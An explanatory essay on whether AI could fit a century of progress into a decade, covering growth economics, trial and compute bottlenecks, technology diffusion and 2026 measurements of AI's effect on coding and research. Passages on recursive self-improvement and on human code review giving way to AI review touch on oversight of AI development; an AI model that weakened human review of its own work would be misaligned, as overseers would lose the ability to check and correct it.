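Kelly's objection is most serious for Amodei's prediction that people will live to 150. A trial to see whether a drug had this effect would take many decades. Amodei hopes instead for a reliable biological marker of ageing that would show within months or years whether a treatment works. But researchers would have to check that the marker predicts how long people live, and the most direct way is to follow people until they die.

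Amodei has a better case on ordinary trials. He argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. Imatinib worked so well that regulators approved it before its large comparative trial had finished. If AI finds much better drugs, it could shorten trials without any change to the rules.

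### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of the speed-up formula. It treats production as a set of tasks that depend on one another, and the tasks that hold back output are its weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write it as:

Y = (Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above one, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another, but if it is below one, every task is essential.

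When σ is 1/2, the equation simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + ⋯. With two tasks at 10 units each, output is 5. Raising one task to a million units brings output to just under 10, and no further increase in that task can bring it to 10.

Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens if machines do some of the tasks in unlimited quantity while everything else stays the same:

gain = (1 / (1 − share))^(σ/(1 − σ))

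Here "share" is the proportion of total costs that those tasks account for. If σ is a half, the result is the same as the speed-up formula gives for instant thinking, except that a share of costs replaces the share of time. The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

| σ | Gain from automating a third of costs | Gain from automating 95% of costs | Share to automate for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
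| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 3.6 times | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times | 90% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8,000 times | 54% |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, if AI supplied unlimited amounts of the office and computer work that accounts for a third of the American economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%.

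Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with AI automating the production of both goods and ideas. If machines keep improving at their historical rate across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. But if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in both cases.

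An earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) also allows for both outcomes. In Jones and Tonetti's summary, bottlenecks may restrain growth, but growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Automation follows a fixed schedule in that model, whereas new ideas speed it up in the more recent one.

The newer figures are preliminary and partly based on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work machines had taken over since 1950 by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". The formula for unlimited automation also doesn't account for people and money moving to the tasks machines can't do, which would ease the bottleneck.

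Weak links matter a great deal for the century-in-a-decade claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. Their formula multiplies thinking and physical inputs together, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly one. Under that assumption, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories.

If σ is 0.5 instead, even unlimited thinking raises research effort only 3.3-fold while laboratories stay the same size. With the λ of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use to account for duplicated work, a decade would then produce roughly 18 years of progress. To fit a century of progress into that decade, the world's laboratories and other physical inputs would have to grow by about 90% a year. The claim therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for research as a whole.

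### Do AI researchers need more computers?

Researchers have tried to measure σ in AI research, where the main physical input is computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu based the more hopeful of their two results on how AI companies changed their mix of people and computing power as computing got cheaper relative to salaries. The companies bought so much more computing power per employee that salaries became a smaller share of total cost, which implies a σ of about 2.6.

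For the other result, they counted experiments the size of the companies' best models instead of measuring raw computing power. Those models had grown so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to about zero, which would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, and their second estimate depends on that number.

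Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, but that they may learn less from such experiments as the best models grow.

They also point out that training a leading model can take three months or more. Forty runs of that length fit in a decade, one after another, so this alone wouldn't prevent a century of progress. It would be a much greater obstacle to the fastest forecasts, since only six fit in a year and a half. Developers might get around it by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by finding more efficient ways to train.

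*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI is to speeding up its own development without extra people or chips. In its model, the strength of this software feedback loop is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities, multiplied by the effect of those abilities on the search for better algorithms. A shortage of computing power for experiments can reduce the second effect and so weaken the loop.

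One analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to measure AI capability. It estimates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, and puts the actual figure at around 9%. The 9% is a rough estimate based on how much engineers say AI helps them, and the researchers think the figure has been rising.

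### Could better experiments replace more experiments?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow research down, but they give several reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade anyway. One is that their claim is about average progress across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine the overall rate. If half of all fields advanced 19 times as fast as before and the other half didn't speed up, the average speedup would be tenfold.

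This works for the claim as worded, but makes the claim less interesting. Many inventions need advances in several fields at once. If a new treatment needed equal amounts of work in a field that had sped up 19-fold and one that hadn't sped up at all, it would be developed only 1.9 times as fast. A decade with a century's worth of mathematics and almost no new medicine would also look little like the last hundred years.

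They also expect simulations to replace some physical experiments, in fields from materials science to the study of how drugs move through the body. AlphaFold shows that this can work, but its developers trained it on more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined experimentally over several decades. Few fields have such a collection. Kelly adds that simulations run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and that researchers must still spend time testing them against reality. Simulation is therefore most useful for choosing which experiments to run.

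MacAskill and Moorhouse's most convincing reply is that AI could design much better experiments. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on making each one as informative as possible.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It tested AI models and human experts on the same eight AI research problems, allowing each attempt up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The model or expert only chose experiments and interpreted results, while a separate AI program wrote the code. To reach the same score, the best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (95% range 1.15 to 4.4).

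That advantage has been doubling about every three months since December 2025. If this continued, it would pass tenfold in a little over six months. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration. Models are reaching the experts' level much sooner, but they aren't surpassing it at the same pace. The problems gave quick feedback and clear scores, so the test can't show whether AI would design better three-year drug trials.

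Experiment design had looked like a weakness only a few months earlier. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex did no better on eight research tasks when it had faster chips. An automated reviewer's average score for its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Extra computing power may not help a system that designs experiments poorly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest running more experiments in parallel. This can save a lot of time even when researchers would normally run them one after another. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature at which a reaction works, out of 1,024 possible settings. Each test takes a week and shows whether the answer is higher or lower. Testing one setting at a time, the chemist can halve the range every week and finish in ten weeks. Running several tests each week would divide the range into more parts,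 so the chemist could finish sooner.

| Tests each week | Weeks needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Halving the time takes only 50% more tests than the slow method, but finishing in one week takes about a hundred times as many. No number of tests can bring the time below a week. Saving time this way also requires the chemist to know the possible answers in advance, which inventors often don't.

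### Three crash programmes

Governments have sometimes tried to hurry invention with almost unlimited money. Three cases show how much this can speed it up, though people did the thinking in all of them.

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Its managers saved time by building plants for three ways of separating uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium, before they knew which approach would work. Workers began building the full-size reactors in Washington State before a pilot reactor in Tennessee had started up.

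Physicists still could not learn some facts until the necessary machines had been built. In the spring of 1944, physicists at Los Alamos received the first plutonium from the pilot reactor and found that it gave off too many stray neutrons for the bomb they had planned. Some had suspected this, but nobody could measure it until a reactor had made the metal. They had to switch to a much harder design. Engineers finished most of the uranium bomb's design months before the plants had produced enough uranium for the bomb.

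Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but few people worked on it until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford in 1939. That delay had little to do with experiments. Florey and Chain showed in 1940 that penicillin protected infected mice. In 1941 they treated a policeman, who began to recover but died after the supply ran out. The American government and drug companies then found better strains of the mould and learned to grow it in deep tanks. American production rose about eightyfold between 1943 and 1944.

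Each batch of mould still took days to grow. During the war, around a thousand chemists tried to avoid the mould by making penicillin from simpler chemicals. They failed, and John Sheehan succeeded only in 1957. Better thinking might have saved many years here.

With the Covid-19 vaccines, very little of the final year was thinking. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. Regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. (The design could be so quick because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and this type of vaccine.)

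Before Covid-19, the fastest vaccine to be developed was for mumps, which took more than four years in the 1960s. Moderna and its partners went faster by overlapping the stages of testing and by making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The final trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and the virus was so widespread that within months there were enough cases to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

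Amodei thinks regulators should have approved such vaccines in about two months. To do that, they would probably have had to rely on antibody levels, or on a trial that deliberately infected volunteers. Moderna's volunteers received their second dose four weeks after the first, and the trial's main result counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second dose. So six of the eight weeks would have passed before an infection in even the first volunteer could count.

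## Would faster invention change the world as quickly?

Inventions change daily life only when people use them. Moderna's vaccine had to be injected before it could protect anyone, and most inventions take far longer than it did to reach their users. If AI fitted a century of discoveries into a decade, daily life would change ten times as fast only if people could also build and adopt the results that much faster.

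### How long do new technologies take to arrive?

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated this delay for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, using data from 166 countries. They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from how its use grew there. Use usually rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still rising steeply probably started late. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

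On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the published version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). The delay has shrunk over time. A technology that appeared ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster. This trend was about as strong before 1950 as after, so computers can't have started it.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

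| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Some of the shrinkage in lags comes from how they are measured. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country in them can have a lag of more than 14 years, whereas a lag for ships could be more than two centuries. The 4G average also leaves out countries that still had no 4G.

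Solar power and electric cars don't fit the trend, partly because of the starting dates. Fink and colleagues count solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954. Its electricity was far too expensive for ordinary use, and engineers spent much of the next 56 years making the cells cheaper. That work is a kind of invention too, so AI might shorten it.

An adoption lag also ends when a technology first reaches a country, which may be long before most people there have it. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Mobile networks are an exception, because many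 countries adopted them without first building many landlines. People might similarly skip many of the inventions in a compressed century.

Like a fixed lag in research, a fixed adoption lag would only delay the change. If invention became ten times faster in 2030 and every invention took 15 years to arrive, a century's worth of inventions would arrive between 2045 and 2055. But this assumes that people can absorb ten times as many changes at once. A factory owner who expects much better machines in two years might also reasonably wait to buy.

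### Why factories gained so little from electricity at first

Power stations were running in London and New York by the early 1880s. Yet in 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). Motors took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network's account of David's argument, this forced owners to stack factories on several floors around the engine and run all the belts at the same speed. Many of the first owners to use electricity put a large motor where the engine had been. They kept the shafts, belts and building, and gained little.

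The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A worker could then run one machine without turning all the shafts, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them round the engine. New factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to 1880–1930 and considers the energy savings less important than the extra output from the same workers and equipment. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s.

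Better thinking might have saved some of those forty years, since an engineer in 1885 could have sketched a single-storey electric factory. But the owner of a steam plant in good condition had good reason to wait until it wore out, and cheap power had to reach the factory first.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI would likely spread much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan summarizes the argument as "Adoption happens at human speed". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people adopting those products. Even after a sudden advance in methods, companies would still have to make reliable products, and customers would have to learn new habits and rewrite their rules. A law professor's review in Jotwell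 adds that buying more chips can't speed up this process.

A "normal" technology in this sense can still be important. Announcing a talk by Narayanan, the Berkman Klein Center (2025) wrote that he expects the effects of advanced AI to unfold slowly, even if they are transformative. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor added that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had thought imminent did not happen.

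Hospitals provide some support for their view. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is good evidence that AI can spread through a profession without replacing it, but because those models couldn't do a radiologist's entire job, it is weaker evidence about AI that could.

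In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that adoption is slow where mistakes can kill people, but thinks the original essay badly underestimates what more capable AI would do. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around itself, a sufficiently capable AI could plan its own introduction, write the software to connect it to a company's systems and train the staff. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. But neither would do much to speed up decisions by hospital regulators or courts.

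Figures from 2026 fit both views. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, less than four years after its release. But the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that August that only about 22% of American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, adoption would take nearly ten years to reach 80%, although it often speeds up in the middle.

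The two figures measure different things. Anyone can open a chatbot in a minute, but a firm may have to change how it works to use AI. Most firms are very small, so the share of employees whose firms use AI could be well above 22%. Neither figure measures how much people use AI. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5–3.5% of work hours on it, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. If use is still that light, a billion users could have had only a small effect on the economy.

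### From one satellite to ten thousand

Unlike satellites, software can spread without anyone building much. SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of Starlink, its internet network, in May 2019, almost 62 years after Sputnik.

Ideas often came long before the hardware needed to carry them out. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke described relay satellites that would stay above one point on the equator by circling the Earth once a day. NASA put the first satellite in such an orbit in 1964, once it had a rocket that could reach it.

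At other times the technology worked before enough people wanted to buy it. Iridium began a satellite telephone service in 1998 with 66 satellites and went bankrupt the next year because few people would pay for the bulky handsets and expensive calls.

Large satellite constellations needed cheaper launches, and SpaceX provided them by landing and reusing the first stage of its rocket. The DC-X, an experimental American rocket, had already taken off and landed upright in 1993, although it never went near orbit. Better thinking might therefore have produced reusable rockets years earlier, but reuse only saves money if a rocket flies often, and few customers then wanted frequent launches. SpaceX also learned from crashes. Two of its boosters hit their landing ship too hard in early 2015 before one landed safely on the ground that December.

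The last stage was mostly permits, manufacturing and launches. SpaceX applied to American regulators in November 2016 and received permission in March 2018. It launched its 10,000th Starlink satellite in October 2025, having averaged about 130 a month since the first batch. To get from the permit to that launch ten times faster, it would have had to build and launch all 10,000 in about nine months, or more than 1,100 a month. Even if design had taken no time, SpaceX would still have needed enough factories, rockets and launch pads to do that.

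The total number of Starlink satellites launched still doubled about every ten months. SpaceX could grow this quickly because it was a tiny part of the world economy and could buy metal, chips and electricity and hire workers from the rest of it. The whole economy has nowhere else to buy from, so it can only double that quickly if it makes more of everything.

### Factories that build factories

If robots could run mines, power stations and factories, and those factories made more robots, industry could grow without waiting for more people. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

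The doubling time of a system of robots, factories and power stations depends on how much new equipment it makes compared with what it already has. Suppose the system makes new equipment worth half its own value each year, while a tenth of the old equipment wears out. If the new equipment works immediately, the system grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year.

| What happens to the new equipment | Doubling time |
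|---|---|
| All of it works immediately | 1.7 years |
| It takes one year to build and install | 2.5 years |
| It takes two years to build and install | 3.1 years |
| It works immediately, but half goes to consumers | 4.6 years |

Today's economy grows much more slowly. American buildings and equipment are worth about $70 trillion, and the country produces roughly $27 trillion a year. If Americans invested all of that output, the stock of buildings and equipment would grow by nearly 40% in a year, before subtracting wear. If they invested a fifth, which is closer to normal, it would grow by about 8%. Growth of 30% would therefore need far more investment, or machines that produce much more for what they cost.

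Limits on energy and land could eventually stop the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Buildings and other development cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the developed area could grow about 67-fold. If land use grew in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would fill all the habitable land in 16 years, after about six doublings of output. Repeating the growth in output since the first stone tools would take roughly 30 doublings. Using land more efficiently would allow more growth.

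Materials and permits would probably limit the pace of change sooner. A new copper mine often takes more than a decade to open because of exploration, construction, permits and objections from people who live nearby. Robots could dig much faster, but they couldn't persuade the neighbours or make a government grant a permit.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, economics researchers then at Epoch AI, also reviewed whether such growth is likely. They offer three arguments that output could grow by 30% a year if AI could do nearly all the work that people do.

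Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument, like Roodman's example, relies on increasing returns. If AI and robots replaced labour, investors could double the number of workers and the amount of research, as well as the number of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate that doubling research in the American economy eventually makes technology about 25% better. Doubling all inputs would then raise output about 2.5-fold.

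This loop can continue despite some scarcity. If land or energy became short, doubling the machines and AI workers might raise output by less than 100%. Growth would still accelerate as long as output rose by more than about 60%, because better technology would make up the difference. But Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration might be brief and end before growth reaches 30%.

Another of their arguments relies only on cheap AI workers, not new technology. They estimate that chips able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, their model reaches 30% growth if people save a fifth of their income, as many Western countries have. The $15,000 estimate seems too low. In their own example, one chip does the work of 1.6 brains and costs $60,000, including three years of electricity, or about $37,500 per worker. At that price, reaching 30% growth in the same model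 would require a saving rate of about 38%, closer to rates in East Asia. They expect chips to keep getting cheaper, which would reduce the effect of the error. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies.

Erdil and Besiroglu's last argument is that automation could cause a huge one-time jump in output. If AI does 90% of tasks in effectively unlimited amounts and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold gain for the same numbers because it keeps people on their original tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu move everyone to the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers. This assumes that people whose work is automated can do the tasks AI can't.

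The speed of the change matters as much as its size. A 100-fold rise averages 58% growth a year if it takes ten years, but less than 30% if it takes more than about 17.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen and judge how likely each is to prevent it.

| Objection | Their reply | Likely to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Restrictions would have to be worldwide and last for decades | Unlikely |
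| Land, energy or capital will run short | There is room for roughly 100-fold growth first | Unlikely |
| Automation will be gradual | The last tasks to go bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI won't reliably do what people want | This would have to keep a large share of tasks for people | Unlikely |
| Research will get harder than expected | Cheap AI workers could be enough without it | Very unlikely |
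| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors have been small, and the growth would still be real | Unlikely |
| People will prefer goods and services from other people | This probably covers only 5–10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Electricity and computers didn't speed up growth | Neither could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit growth | Those limits are still very far away | Very unlikely |

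Erdil and Besiroglu's reply on regulation is one of their weaker ones. Britain banned the export of many machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines and plans abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but governments have been much more successful at restricting what people build at home. Planning laws, for example, have held back housing in some rich cities for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu think the economic and military value of AI would overwhelm such restrictions, which is plausible but untested.

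They take gradual automation more seriously. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. They find an 80-year transition implausible, and think the slowest likely one would take 30 to 40 years. Most of the growth would come near the end, because the last tasks that need humans would limit output until they were automated. But AI might master office work long before robots can repair old plumbing, and nobody knows how long that gap would be.

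Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can be high. For illustration, suppose there were nine independent objections, five with a 15% chance of being right and four with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one was right would be 64%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true chance is lower because the objections are connected. For example, if intelligence turns out to be very good at getting round one bottleneck, it will probably be good at getting round others.

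They conclude that if AI able to do people's work arrives this century, explosive growth is about as likely as not. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonable but warn against high confidence, because their models describe economies unlike any that has existed.

### What other economists expect

Davidson's 2021 report used similar reasoning but reached a lower figure. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if developers build sufficiently advanced AI.

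Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, models the idea with a simple equation in which machines can fully replace human workers. Since people can make more of every input in the equation, he concludes that no fixed input limits growth. But the equation leaves out land, which he treats as the scarce input before industrialization. If machines became cheap and plentiful, land could become the scarce input again.

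More recent papers differ mainly on how much work AI will be able to do. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that if AI can do all the essential work, output will eventually grow as fast as computing power does. People might still do some jobs, but growth wouldn't depend on them. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth eventually slows if even a few tasks always need people.

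The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives a much smaller estimate for the near future, that AI will raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He assumes that firms will find AI worth using for tasks that make up only about a twentieth of the economy. His forecast could therefore be right about the next decade even if Erdil and Besiroglu are right about AI that can do nearly everything.

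## Is AI already speeding up research and invention?

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough programming and research for people to measure the effects directly instead of relying on models of the economy. The results are easy to misread because some measure the share of the work that AI does, some measure how much work gets finished, and others measure how fast a field advances.

A team could let AI write all its code, then spend the time saved on checking it. AI's share of the coding would be 100%, but the team would finish no more than before. Or the team might finish twice as many programs but make no faster progress, because nobody wanted half of them. The century-in-a-decade claim is about the rate of progress, which is harder to measure than AI's share of the work or the amount a team produces.

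### How much of the work does AI do?

Some of the highest figures come from Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI does the whole job alone. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over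 25% of its research and development* reports that more than 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, were working at the company at any one time.

Anthropic based the index on internal messages and documents, and notes that it used its own models to rate them. Those records are private, so outsiders can't easily replicate the index.

AI can write a large share of code while raising programmers' output only slightly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (small, self-contained pieces of code) and ran it on more than 30 million code changes by about 160,000 programmers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of the functions that American programmers published in Python, a popular programming language, but that it raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. If people had written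 as much as before and AI had added the rest, there would have been 41% more code. The two measures don't match exactly, but AI seems mostly to have written code that people would otherwise have written themselves.

### How much more gets finished?

Anthropic reports a much bigger gain in output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. In March, it polled 130 members of its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

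There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In a randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may be out of date, but people can still misjudge their own speed. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of 16 staff, concluding that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample.

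Records of finished work are more reliable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, sets of code changes that an engineer submits for others to check. By April 2026 the average engineer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 before the order.

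To estimate how much of this increase AI had caused, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. This gave a rise of 46%. The estimate is uncertain because the programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

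They also checked whether programmers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, but the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the extra output was expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per programmer, and more than tenfold per pull request. Spending seems to have risen similarly at OpenAI, where a chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

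People couldn't check the code as fast as AI wrote it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from 19% to 84%. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, although some faults take longer to appear. Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck and now has Claude check every proposed change.

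In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code through to the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

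| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage because people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. This is lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy, which means that human work limits output more tightly. If a value of 0.25 held throughout research, by Jones and Tonetti's formula machines would have to do the tasks that account for 99.9% of costs to raise output tenfold.

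Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find the good ones.

### Is AI itself improving faster?

AI research is the field where a speed-up should appear first, because its researchers have the best tools and don't need physical experiments. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic notes that this length used to double about every seven months but now doubles roughly every four. It rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later.

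*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch AI analysis, finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code at that time, so AI's help with research is unlikely to have caused the speed-up. Since then the index has risen at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year, even though AI's share of the work has grown enormously.

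AI may have contributed to progress even if the index is steady. If each advance in AI takes more research than the last, researchers may have needed AI's help just to keep up the pace. New models also take months to build, so a speed-up that began in the summer of 2026 would barely show in September's scores. Amodei says a drastic speed-up did begin then. In its own assessments, however, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

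Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the index makes AI research about 9% more productive, short of the 15% needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They assume that 15% more research eventually makes AI software about 15% more efficient, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, that much extra efficiency adds about one point to the index. If each point raised research by 15%, it would therefore lead to another point, which would lead to another. At 9%, each point leads to only about 0.6 of a point, so the gains shrink with every round.

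The 9% comes from Anthropic's poll, in which staff reported a fourfold gain. In early 2025, when Claude Code came out, AI tools had no clear effect on how fast engineers worked. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 16 points higher than the one Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to multiply research about ninefold.

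This calculation could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it covers only human work, whereas research also needs computing power. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so AI may have been adding more by the end of it than at the start. Two of the paper's writers call their calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

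### Can AI choose what to work on?

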